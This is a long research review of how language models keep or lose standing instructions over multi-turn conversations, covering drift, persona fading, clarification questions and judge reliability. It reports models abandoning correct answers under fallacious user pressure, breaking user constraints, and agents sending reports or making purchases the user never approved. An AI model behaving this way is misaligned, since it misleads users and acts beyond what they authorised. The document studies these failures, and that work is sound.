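P(right | objection) = P(right) × P(objection | right) / P(objection)

where P(objection) = P(right) × P(objection | right) + P(wrong) × P(objection | wrong).

Suppose users object to 10% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If a model's confidence in its answer was 90%, an objection should reduce it to 64%, so the model should check its work but probably keep the answer. If its confidence was only 60%, an objection should reduce it to 23%, and changing the answer may be reasonable.

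A user who believes the answer is 6:15 will probably keep saying so whether or not it's true, so repeating the objection adds very little information. The simulated user in SPINE did offer new arguments, but most were deliberately fallacious and gave the model no good reason to change its position.

A fair test should therefore also include users who are right. Suppose a model gives 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user challenges all 100, offering the correct answer to the 20 it got wrong. A model that never changes its answers ends with 80 correct, and one that always switches to the user's answer ends with 20. A model that wrongly abandons 10 correct answers but fixes 15 mistakes ends with 85. If the test only included users who are wrong, the model that never changes its answers would get the best score.

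## Why adherence declines: forgetting, failure to apply, or the model's own text

The simulated user in SPINE argued until the model gave in, but models also stop following standing instructions when the user doesn't argue. In a case from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product above $50. Eight turns later, it recommended $349 headphones.

Adherence could decline for several reasons. The instruction may lose influence as more text separates it from the reply. The model may be able to repeat the instruction on request but fail to apply it. Or the model may be imitating its own earlier replies, so that one violation leads to more. The right remedy depends on the cause, since repeating an instruction does not remove the earlier violations that the model may be imitating.

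### An experiment that would tell them apart

Suppose a user asks in round 1 for every answer to be in French, but by round 30 half of the model's replies are in English. A researcher could keep the user's questions, make one change, and regenerate the round 30 reply.

| Change | If distance is the cause | If failure to apply is the cause | If the model's own replies are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
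| Repeat the instruction beside the latest question | More French | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translate the earlier English replies into French | Little effect | Little effect | More French |
| Ask which language the user wanted | Often wrong | Right | Right |

Translating the model's replies keeps the conversation about the same length, so any improvement in adherence would have to come from the content of the replies. If adherence declines for several reasons, each change would recover part of the loss.

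Failure to apply a rule can't explain a decline by itself, because a model that can't apply the rule should break it in round 1 too. This failure can explain a decline only if something makes the rule harder to apply in later rounds.

Existing benchmark curves can't replace this experiment. In Canaverde and colleagues' SEQUOR, accuracy returned to about its starting level when the user replaced a constraint, even in round 41. Distance could explain this, since the new constraint was close to the reply, but so could the absence of earlier replies in which the model had tried and failed to follow the new constraint.

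### Attention decay

The best-known account of how instructions lose influence comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave two copies of a chat model different system prompts and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. For example, one copy might be told to reply in French and the other to respond with lots of joy. They then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and generated the reply again. A short program scored the reply, for instance by estimating the probability that it was in French.

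Across 200 conversations, Llama-2-70B followed its own system prompt less and less, and gradually began to follow its partner's. The researchers call the first trend *instruction drift* and also found it in GPT-3.5.

Their proposed cause is *attention decay*. To produce each new token, a chat model gives a weight to every token in its input, and it does this separately in many components called attention heads. The weights in each head add up to 1, so all the text competes for a fixed total. If a head weighted every token equally, a prompt of P tokens among t others would receive a share of

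P / (P + t)

If attention were spread evenly, a 50-token prompt would get half of it with 50 other tokens in the input, but only about 5% with 1,000. Text from before an instruction also takes a share, so even a recent instruction could get little attention in a long conversation. This could help explain why accuracy fell in SEQUOR's Everything regime, where no active constraint was more than 15 rounds old.

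The observed pattern was less smooth than the formula. In one attention head of a smaller Llama 2 model, the system prompt's share of attention stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies. Li and colleagues suggest that the model's own text stays close to the prompt in the model's internal representation, while its conversation partner's text brings in unrelated material. They present attention decay as a hypothesis because they observed only that it occurs alongside instruction drift.

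Their remedy, *split-softmax*, increases the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and reduces the other weights to keep the total at 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The researchers compared this with repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, and measured how much each method lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. For the same drop in MMLU score, split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions overall, although repetition worked better in later rounds.

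Extra attention to an instruction might make a model follow it more closely whatever the original problem was, so the method's success doesn't prove that attention decay caused the decline. The conversations also contained the model's own replies, which it could have imitated. If it slipped into English in round 3, more English in round 4 would be expected under either explanation.

### Testing the effect of distance directly

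Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, removed the model's own replies from the experiment. Xiang gave small language models two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and compared the model's internal states at each point in that text. Any difference had to come from the prompts. It shrank roughly in proportion to

t^−α

where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt. In trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first few layers. At α = 0.6, ten times as much text leaves a quarter of the difference.

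Xiang then boosted attention to the prompt enough to offset the dilution that equal weighting would cause. In a late layer of a 160-million-parameter model, α fell from 0.65 to 0.25, while an equally strong boost to another stretch of text lowered it only to 0.53. This is much better evidence that dilution weakens a prompt, at least inside small models.

The evidence about behaviour is more limited. Xiang told Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer only in French, while a user writing in English kept asking for the next chapter. Without the boost, 78% of conversations stayed entirely in French over eight rounds, compared with 84% and 91% at two boost strengths. Each condition had only 32 conversations, and Xiang describes the differences as trends. In a separate test with single long replies, the boost had the side effect of raising the share of outputs that discussed the instruction itself from 19% to between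 56% and 69%.

Another of Xiang's experiments shows how a model's own text can preserve an instruction. After two small models had written freely for 512 tokens, a classifier given only their recent text could no longer detect small differences in the prompt's wording, but it could still identify the prompt's language 81% to 84% of the time. According to Xiang, the prompt sets the language of the first few words, and the model then continues in the language of what it has already written.

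### Personas that fade

Developers often use the system prompt to assign a *persona*, a character or role that the model should maintain. *Persona drift* is the gradual loss of that persona. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) studied it in seven models over more than 100 rounds of conversation, using eight fictional characters such as HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user wanted practical help, such as a shortbread recipe.

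The models got worse at showing knowledge of the character, matching its speaking style and staying in character consistently, especially in the practical conversations. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's expected traits and towards the answers the same model gave without a persona. The longest conversations had 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, well within every model's context window, so the system prompt was still in the input.

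We would expect a return to default behaviour if the instruction had lost influence. Simple imitation explains the return less well, because the early replies were in character and should have helped the model stay there, as the French text did in Xiang's account. But a persona can fade without any clear violation. Each reply could be slightly less like Lestat than the one before, and the model could then imitate the weaker version.

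The difference between the two kinds of conversation also has several possible explanations. Interview questions keep bringing the character up, so they may work as reminders. A shortbread recipe leaves less room for a vampire's personality and adds ordinary assistant text to the history. As the practical conversations grew longer, the quality of answers to general requests eventually fell too, even for models without a persona. Those requests were in the latest message, so distance from the instruction can't explain that decline.

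### Does the decline level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level. They measured how far a model's probabilities for the next token diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for behaviour consistent with the user's goal. In conversations of eight to ten rounds, three open-weight models fluctuated within a fairly narrow range. For divergence D, the researchers fitted

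change in D = a + b × D

If b is negative, high values of D tend to fall back, and the predicted change is zero when D equals −a/b. Reminding Llama-3.1-8B of the goal lowered this estimated equilibrium from 20.4 to 17.6.

A negative b is weak evidence of a stable level, because random variation can also produce one. A lower value usually follows an unusually high one, even if the average is slowly rising. A model can also differ from GPT-4.1 and still obey the user.

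In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) found no levelling off with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In 1,200 conversations, a model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 of them by the student. Four LLM judges rated 18 symptoms after every four turns, for a total score between 0 and 54.

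| What the program added during the conversation | First score | Last score | Reduction in later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| A general reminder of the persona, at fixed points | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| The full persona description, at fixed points | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Advice on which behaviours to correct, when scores had shifted | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Triggering the reminder or the full description only when scores had shifted made little difference, with reductions of 27% and 38%.

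Repeating the persona description helped mainly while it was in the input. The program showed it for one reply and then removed it. On average, scores rose by 0.8 points between ratings when the program had repeated the description and fell by 5.2 when it hadn't, although the second figure includes the steep decline at the start. This supports the idea that distance matters, but scores didn't return to their starting level, so distance is unlikely to be the whole cause. Part of the shortfall arises because each rating covered two of the student's replies, only one of which came directly after the repeated description.

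The specific advice worked best, which suggests that models also had trouble turning a general description into behaviour. However, the model that wrote the advice was given scores for the same 18 symptoms that the judges rated, so it could tailor the advice to the test. The student may also have had fewer reasons to show symptoms once they had described their day.

Leins and colleagues don't think their results necessarily contradict those of Dongre and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. They add that in task-based conversations, the other speaker's requests may keep reminding the model of its goal.

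### Models that still know the rule

Recall tests are evidence against the simplest version of the forgetting explanation. In *Models Recall What They Violate*, Gemini Flash-Lite could still state its constraints after each of five rounds of pressure, but the share of conversations in which it broke them rose from 42% in round 1 to 79% in round 2 and 87% in round 5. Most of the increase came between rounds 1 and 2, and a gradual loss of the constraints' influence would not normally produce such a sudden change.

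If a model correctly recites a rule when asked, that doesn't show that the rule has kept its full influence, because the question points the model to the rule. Failure to apply is therefore better treated as a description of what happens than as a separate cause. It means that the rule is still available to the model, but doesn't explain why the model applies it less often as the conversation continues.

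### Learning from its own mistakes, in the wrong direction

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of length from the effect of a model's own errors. Their prompt listed five-letter words, each with a number. In each round, the user named a word and the model added that word's number to a running total. The researchers filled the history with artificial answers and controlled how many were wrong.

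When every earlier answer in the history is correct, any loss of accuracy by round 100 comes from length. Smaller models lost accuracy, but three models with more than 200 billion parameters remained almost perfect. When the researchers made more of the answers in a history of the same length wrong, even the large models became less accurate. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carried-over arithmetic errors can't explain the result.

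Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that models learn to predict likely text, and after a series of mistakes, another mistake is a likely continuation. Larger models are better at this kind of prediction, which may be why increasing model size didn't solve the problem.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected by errors in their previous answers, even when all of those answers were wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer to those answers. Self-conditioning may therefore be less of a problem for current reasoning models, although the task, keeping a running total, is much simpler than most conversations.

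### Replacing replies with "Acknowledged"

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026), Li, Li and colleagues tested how models' own replies affect the way they handle requests given in pieces. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B on the six kinds of sharded task from Laban and colleagues' benchmark. After each conversation, they kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again.

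Across 2,973 conversations, the edit raised the average score by 0.027, from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Receiving the request in pieces had lowered models' scores by between 0.137 (Luna) and 0.224 (Qwen), so the edit recovered only about a seventh of the average loss.

The average combines large effects in opposite directions.

| Conversations | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| All | +0.027 |
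| DeepSeek V3.2, all tasks | −0.149 |
| Calls to software tools, all models | +0.223 |
| Python functions, all models | −0.133 |

Earlier replies may contain useful work, such as a function that needs only one more change. Replacing them removes that work along with any mistakes, so the average gain probably understates the harm from bad replies.

The edit also shortens the input. To test whether this mattered, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. On a set of 264 conversations, scores rose by 0.069 with the short replacements and 0.068 with the long ones, so the gain didn't come simply from a shorter history. These figures aren't directly comparable with 0.027, which comes from the much larger set.

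On tasks with right or wrong answers, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures. The net gain was 108 of 1,924 conversations, or 5.6 percentage points, which is smaller than those percentages suggest because there were more than twice as many successes as failures to begin with. Some changes in both directions may have been random, since the researchers compared each new reply with the original result and not with a second attempt from the unedited history.

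They also tried editing one reply at a time. They chose 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when given the complete request. After each edit, the model rewrote all the later replies. At least one edit improved the final result in 63.7% of these conversations. Averaged across conversations, 31.5% of edits helped, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% hurt.

A single bad reply did not necessarily cause 63.7% of the failures, because some edits may have helped by luck. There were about six edits per conversation. If each had an independent 10% chance of helping by luck, 47% of conversations would have at least one helpful edit. When the researchers ran 60 of the most influential edits three times each, 17 didn't have the same kind of effect every time.

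Helpful edits were no more common near the end of a conversation. In Qwen3-14B, the only model whose internals the researchers examined, attention to a reply also didn't predict whether editing it would help. Xiang warns that attention weights can be misleading, because trained models give a lot of weight to certain tokens that carry no specific information about the prompt. The falling attention share in the 2024 paper by Li and colleagues is therefore weak evidence by itself that the system prompt was losing influence.

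### Do the results carry over to standing instructions?

When a user gives a request in pieces, the model's early replies often contain guesses about missing details. Removing those replies removes the wrong guesses. With a standing instruction, the model has the rule from the start, and its early replies may be good examples of how to follow it.

Replacing replies with "Acknowledged" could then make adherence worse. *Hy-MultiTurn* found a similar effect, in that removing the substance of good replies often lowered scores on easily overlooked constraints. The gain of 0.027 therefore can't be used to estimate how the same edit would affect adherence to a rule about language or length, and the edit could even reduce it.

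The broader finding, that the content of earlier replies matters apart from their length, is more likely to carry over. *IHDec* (2026) comes closest to testing it on standing instructions. Its conversations included user demands that conflicted with the system prompt, and replacing the model's earlier replies with "I understand" reduced the decline in adherence over the conversation. The benefit may be smaller in ordinary chats, where replies probably contain fewer violations than replies to a user who is trying to override the system prompt.

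If imitation matters, the same edit should help a model that has been breaking a rule and hurt one that has been following it. Imitation would also help explain why accuracy declined over the rounds in SEQUOR but not in ComplexIF, where a strong model wrote the earlier replies.

Imitation seems a more likely cause than lost influence when a large model breaks a clear, checkable rule within a few dozen rounds. The large models that Sinha and colleagues tested performed well with distance alone, although only on one simple task. The evidence for lost influence is stronger in small models and in personas, which fade even when the conversation begins in character, but no study has fully separated it from imitation in those cases either.

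SEQUOR would be well suited to the missing experiment. Its questions rarely depend on one another, so researchers could replace a model's earlier replies without making the next question confusing. They could compare the model's accuracy in round 50 after 49 replies that follow the rule, 49 that break it, and 49 of its own, then repeat each version with a reminder of the rule.

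## Mutual understanding: clarification, repair and what was agreed

Most of the tests so far assume that the meaning of an instruction is clear and check whether the model follows it. But the user and the model can understand the same words differently. Suppose the user planning dinners asks for Saturday's meal to be light, meaning easy to cook. The model takes "light" to mean low in calories and suggests a salad with 12 ingredients. It has followed its own interpretation of the instruction, and a judge with the same interpretation would pass the reply.

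Research on grounding uses a stricter standard, under which an instruction becomes common ground only when both sides have reason to believe they understand it the same way.

### Presentation and acceptance

Clark and Brennan, following a 1989 model by Clark and Schaefer, divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the *presentation phase*, one person says something for the other to consider. In the *acceptance phase*, the other person gives evidence that they understood it. The contribution is complete when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes.

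In one of their examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers no. Before that "yeah", Alan had spoken the words of a question but hadn't succeeded in asking it.

Evidence of understanding can be continued attention, an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", or a relevant next turn, such as an answer to a question. In a text chat, the next turn is often the only evidence available. Traum points out in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems* that the next turn is strong evidence only if it wouldn't have made sense without the turn before it.

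The model's first reply in the dinner conversation listed seven dinners in 45 words. The list is good evidence that the model registered the request, because a list of dinners would be odd if nobody had asked for one. The length is weak evidence that the model registered the 60-word limit, because a model might write 45 words without a limit.

Acceptance in this sense means understanding, not agreement. Traum prefers the word "acknowledge" because a person can understand a proposal and still reject it. Both understanding and agreement matter when an AI assistant acts on the user's behalf.

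### Grounding acts

The two phases are hard to track during a conversation, because it may not be clear until later whether a presentation has ended. Traum instead proposes a set of *grounding acts*, each tied to a single utterance, so that a system can update its record after each one. The table shows five of the seven acts.

| Act | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initiate | Introduces new content | The user asks for a light meal on Saturday |
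| Request repair | Signals a lack of understanding | The model asks whether "light" means low in calories or easy to cook |
| Repair | Corrects a possible misunderstanding | The user says it means easy to cook |
| Acknowledge | Shows or claims understanding | The model says it will suggest something quick |
| Cancel | Drops the content before it becomes common ground | The user decides to eat out instead |

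Later papers call the model's question in the second row a *clarification question*. If the model had suggested the salad without asking, the user could still have made the repair, but only after reading a useless recipe.

A system may also acknowledge information plausibly but be unable to use it later. Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026) call this an "illusion of grounding" in *Frame of Reference*. They wrote 400 questions about conversations between people, and each question refers to something indirectly, such as the sofa in the room with the TV. On questions about location in one set of conversations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 38% with the full conversation, 26% with a summary, and 6% or 16% with retrieved excerpts, depending on the search method.

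### How often models ask

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared GPT-3.5 with people in 300 conversations covering emotional support, English lessons and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 received the real conversation up to that point and wrote its own version of the message.

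The researchers counted clarification questions, acknowledgements and *follow-up questions*, which ask for more detail about something already understood. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4 then labelled the full set.

| Share of messages | People | GPT-3.5 |
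|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions, emotional support | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| Follow-up questions, English lessons | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Acknowledgements, emotional support | 12.9% | 1.1% |
| Clarification questions, emotional support | 3.1% | 0% |
| Clarification questions, English lessons | 3.8% | 0.6% |

Overall, the paper reports that the model's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act. The gap varied widely, and in English lessons GPT-3.5 asked almost as many follow-up questions as the teachers. The definition of an acknowledgement widened part of the gap, because a message counted only if it did nothing but acknowledge, so a long reply that began with "I understand" didn't qualify.

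Training may explain some of the difference. When the researchers trained a small model to favour the better-rated of two replies, its choices about when to use each act matched people's less and less. In the training data, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions led it to ask too many. In emotional support, follow-up questions rose to 42.3% of its messages, well above the human rate. Its agreement with people about when to ask follow-up questions rose from a kappa of 0.12 to 0.26, but its agreement about when to ask clarification questions was no better than chance.

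### Chat logs and the Rifts test

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) looked for similar acts in logs from WildChat and Bing Chat, where people used OpenAI's models. They compared these logs with MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the booking assistant, and used GPT-4o-mini to label the turns.

| Share of that speaker's turns | Model as assistant | Person as assistant |
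|---|---|---|
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| Assistant gives much more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

According to the paper's summary, models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification. The humans in that comparison are the models' own users, who have a different role. People who played the assistant initiated clarification as rarely as the models did. The difference in corrections is stronger evidence, although booking a train leaves less room for misunderstanding than the open-ended requests in WildChat. The finding on follow-up questions is also better supported, since users asked 15.6 times as many as the models but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants.

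Misunderstandings also tended to cluster. In WildChat, users were dealing with a failure of understanding in 12% of first turns. After such a turn, they were doing so again in the next turn 30% of the time. Early failures may cause later ones, or some requests may be harder throughout.

The researchers then built a test, Rifts, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. They trained a small model to predict from the opening message alone what the user would do next, and chose messages for which its prediction was correct and confident. If the user built on the reply in the original conversation, the tested model should ask a follow-up question. If the user had to clarify something or fix a misunderstanding, it should ask a clarification question. For the remaining messages, it should ask neither.

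Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, averaged 23.2%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They were right 96.1% of the time when no question was needed and 2.2% of the time when one was. Only 139 of the 578 test messages needed no question, so a model that never asked one would score 24%. The low average is therefore mostly due to how rarely these models ask questions.

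It is less clear that they should have asked every time. One message that supposedly needs clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?", and a list of common causes seems a reasonable answer. The answers counted as correct depend on what users did after an older model's reply, which doesn't always show what the best reply would have been.

Llama-3.1-8B reached 54.5% when a predictor selected the kind of question for it to ask. However, a similar predictor had helped choose the test messages, which probably made this remedy look more effective than it would elsewhere. Rifts also scores only the first reply, so it doesn't test whether a model retains anything from earlier turns. It can still receive the top grade for common ground in the audit by Vishwarupe and colleagues.

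### Clarification tests in 2026

Newer models still rarely ask for clarification. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that fewer than 11% of incomplete requests led to a question.

The VagueBench benchmark starts with 250 detailed requests to a commercial assistant and removes information in two steps. One request asks for a summary of an article in five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications. The first step hides the task but keeps the details, so the user asks the model to "work on" the article in five bullet points with that focus. The second leaves only "Help me work on this article". A simulated user knows the full request and reveals a missing detail only when the model asks about it, so the benchmark can score how useful the model's questions are as well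 as how many it asks.

VagueBench treats a clarifying question as the correct reply to both shortened versions. That seems right for the second, but most people would guess that the first is a request for a summary, and a model that wrote one would probably satisfy the user.

Models may sometimes fail to ask for clarification even when they can tell that a question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models on factual questions such as "Who was the president?", which doesn't specify a year. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised many of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When asked to answer the questions instead, no model requested clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones. But most models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so their judgements would be a poor guide to when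 to ask.

### When a suggestion becomes an instruction

An assistant can also introduce something that the user never accepts. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether personal agents, which can send messages or make purchases for a user, distinguish what the user accepted from what the assistant only introduced.

In one scenario, a friend from painting class invites the user to an open house. The assistant offers to accept, and adds that from now on it will accept every invitation when the user's calendar is free. Months later, a coworker named Kevin invites the user for drinks on a free evening.

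| How the user responded to the proposal | What the agent should do about Kevin's invitation |
|---|---|
| Made it the default | Accept the invitation |
| Asked how to remove grass stains from jeans | Ask the user |
| Agreed, but only for friends from painting class | Ask the user |
| Agreed, then later told the assistant to ask first | Ask the user |

Agreement adds a constraint to I_k, while the question about grass stains leaves it unchanged. A fifth version omits the proposal. The benchmark has 160 scenarios in five versions each, for a total of 800 basic tests. Each conversation history covers 18 sessions over roughly two to five months.

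There are two main scores. *Sensitivity* is the share of matched pairs in which the agent acts when the user has accepted the proposal and asks when the user has ignored it. *Contextual selectivity* is the share of pairs in which the agent acts within the limits the user set and asks outside them. An agent that always acts or always asks scores zero on both.

Across four models and six ways of supplying the history, sensitivity ranged from 0 to 0.23 and selectivity from 0 to 0.43. An agent that ignored the user's response and acted at random with probability *p* would have an expected sensitivity of

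p × (1 − p)

which can be as high as 0.25. None of the sensitivity scores is therefore good evidence that an agent took the user's acceptance into account.

Even with the whole history, sensitivity was only between 0.03 and 0.14, and in 71% of the errors the agent had the evidence it needed. In one case, the assistant had offered to send market reports to clients without approval, and the user had responded by asking about a basketball game. All four models later sent a report without checking.

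A memory system can record an assistant's proposal as the user's preference. In one scenario, the assistant recommended audiobooks read by their authors, and the user changed the subject. LangMem, one such system, recorded that the user preferred these audiobooks, and all four models then bought one without asking.

Memory systems lost information in other ways too. LangMem erred most often when writing the notes. With A-Mem, 55% of errors arose because the search missed stored evidence. A search may miss a reply such as "Perfect, make that the default", which shares few words with a later request about Kevin's drinks.

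More complete notes could make performance worse. With Qwen3.8-Flash and the memory system Mem0, adding the text of the assistant's proposals to the notes raised the share of ignored proposals that the agent carried out from 26% to 53%. Also recording whether the user had accepted each proposal lowered the share to 29%. In another test, with reasoning switched on throughout, DeepSeek-Flash's sensitivity was 0.07 when it received only the proposals and 0.73 when it also received their status. The model could often use a proposal's status when the notes included it.

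Chen and colleagues also examined two complete agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. The agents stored 22% to 65% of ignored proposals, and recorded 86% to 100% of those they stored as confirmed information or facts about the user. Overall, they wrongly recorded about 19% to 63% of all ignored proposals in this way.

The proposed remedy, Grounding Layer, records what the user accepted in a list of arrangements, each with its status, scope and supporting dialogue. It checks the list and the original conversation before the agent takes a consequential action. With the full history, it raised DeepSeek-Flash's sensitivity from 0.06 to 0.56 and lowered its rate of unauthorised actions from 51% to 13%. A large improvement is unsurprising because the system enforces much the same rules that the benchmark scores, but it is useful that the system works on top of existing memory systems.

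Real users are less clear than those in the benchmark. Of 395 proposals that assistants made in WildChat, users explicitly agreed without conditions to 7%, went along with 41% without saying so, and didn't respond to 24%. Someone who lets an assistant accept one invitation hasn't necessarily agreed to a lasting rule. In a smaller test with DeepSeek-Flash, the agent acted on proposals at the same rate, 31%, whether the user had gone along with them or ignored them.

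### Are the questions worth the trouble?

One could object that an assistant only needs to follow instructions, because users come for an answer, every clarifying question makes them do more work, and they can correct a reply if it is wrong.

Clark and Brennan's theory partly supports this. They argue that people try to minimise their combined effort, and that every extra turn adds to it. Their standard for understanding also depends on the purpose of the conversation, so they don't expect people to confirm everything. As a rough rule, if a question would fully resolve the doubt, it is worth asking when

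chance of a misreading × cost of the mistake > cost of the question

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model has misread "light", and a bad suggestion would waste 30 seconds. The expected loss is 6 seconds, so a question that takes 10 seconds isn't worth asking. The model could instead suggest an omelette and mention that it assumed "light" meant easy to cook.

Asking for confirmation is more worthwhile when a mistake is hard to undo. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, an assistant had proposed booking campsites automatically, but the user had never agreed, so booking without asking could not be justified as following an instruction. A later booking required a non-refundable $95 deposit. Three models asked for confirmation when they had only their usual notes, but went ahead once the notes included the proposal. If there is a 20% chance that the user doesn't want the booking, the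 expected loss is $19, which far outweighs the inconvenience of a short question.

More turns don't always mean more work. *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of people with pairs of models in a game about finding which pictures both players had. On average, people used 74 turns and 338 words and scored 16.6 out of 18, while GPT-4.1 used 15 turns and 800 words and scored 15.0. Short exchanges were more efficient than long descriptions, at least in a game where each player has information the other needs.

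There is less evidence that repair improves the outcome of a conversation. In the technical support chats that Sarkar and colleagues studied, people left 31% of 36 requests for repair unanswered when they made no progress, and 23% of 75 when they made some progress or solved the problem. With so few requests, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Needless questions are also a problem, because users would have to keep approving things they had already agreed to. With DeepSeek-Flash, Hermes asked for redundant confirmation in 68% of cases and OpenJarvis in 89%, even with memory switched on.

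How often an agent asks questions is a poor measure of how well it works with its user. In workplace tasks described in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions and succeeded in 3%, while Claude asked far less often and succeeded in 11%. The models may differ in ability for other reasons, so these results don't show that asking questions did any harm.

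A fair test therefore has to penalise unnecessary questions as well as missing ones. *LHAW* (2026) flags questions that an agent repeats, questions that the task description already answers, and sets with too many questions for the improvement they bring. VagueBench includes the complete requests for the same reason. A model that Zhang and colleagues trained to choose useful questions obtained missing information on over 88% of vague requests without asking too much about complete ones. The complete requests contain several details and the vaguest are only a few words long, so telling them apart may be easier than deciding when to ask in the middle of a real conversation.

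## How far the scores can be trusted: judges and simulated users

For most of the scores so far, code or a language model decides whether each reply passes, and in many tests a script or another model plays the user. Mistakes by the judge or the simulated user can change a score even when the tested model behaves the same.

### Three ways to judge a reply

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
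|---|---|---|
| Code | The reply and a rule precise enough to program | It can't reliably check rules about meaning |
| LLM judge with the transcript | The whole conversation and general criteria | The judge has to work out what the history requires |
| LLM judge with a rubric question | The last reply and a question written for that item | The judge ignores anything the question leaves out |

Code works well for checking a 60-word limit but badly for checking that a recipe respects the nut allergy. A program that searched for "almond" would pass a tart filled with frangipane, which contains almonds, and fail a recipe described as "free of almonds".

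Requirements like this need a judge that can interpret the reply. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues tested two ways of using an LLM judge on MultiChallenge replies that people had already marked. In the first, the judge read the full conversation and the pass and fail criteria for the category. In the second, it answered a rubric question about the last reply. The paper reports 36% agreement with the human raters for the first method and 93% for the second, though its results by category give slightly higher totals.

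| Category | Agreement with people, full transcript | Agreement with people, rubric question |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 44.4% | 92.3% |
| Inference memory | 37.5% | 94.6% |
| Version editing | 31.8% | 94.9% |
| Self-coherence | 31.1% | 94.1% |
| Overall | 37.3% | 94.0% |

People failed about 77% of these replies, so a judge that failed every reply without reading it would have agreed with them about 77% of the time. The transcript judge agreed with them only 36% of the time, so it must have passed more than half of the replies that people failed.

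The likely reason is that judging from the transcript requires the same skill as the test itself. The judge has to notice the allergy and connect it to the dessert, which is what the tested models failed to do. GPT-4o, the main judge, passed only 12.5% of the items when it took the test. With a rubric question, a person has already made that connection, so GPT-4o only has to look for nuts in the recipes. The rubric judge also had much less text to read, which may account for part of the improvement.

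### What 93% agreement leaves out

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues left out items whose rubric question was too hard for current models to judge, so the agreement figure might be lower on a less selective set.

Judging errors can also cancel out in an average. Overall human and automatic scores for the six original models differed by at most 1.6 points, and the ranking was the same. But in instruction retention, o1-preview scored 34.3% with human raters and 28.6% with the LLM judge, a difference of about four items. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 31.4% with both, so it ranked below o1-preview with human raters and above it with the LLM judge.

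A judge can also agree with people about a badly written question, which is one reason Gupta and Siegel revised some of the items in 2026. They report that their new judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised agreement with people by more than 5 percentage points, but they don't give either percentage. If the old judge still agreed with people 94% of the time, the new one agrees more than 99% of the time. The old judge may instead be less accurate on replies from newer models, in which case evaluators need to recheck their judges as models change.

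A judge might also favour its own replies or those of related models. Gemini models rank near the top of MultiChallenge, and SEQUOR's judge is one of the models it scores. *SimulatorArena* looked for this bias in five models that rated documents and tutoring conversations and found no evidence of it. That is reassuring, but rating writing quality is a different task from checking constraints.

### How accurate is SEQUOR's judge?

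SEQUOR's judge checks whether a single reply satisfies a single constraint. It doesn't need the conversation history, because the script determines which constraints are active in each round.

To choose a judge, Canaverde and colleagues paired 500 constraints with 500 questions. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 each wrote two answers for every pair, one meant to follow the constraint and one meant to break it.

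| Candidate judge | Compliant answers accepted | Violating answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 84.9% | 98.1% |
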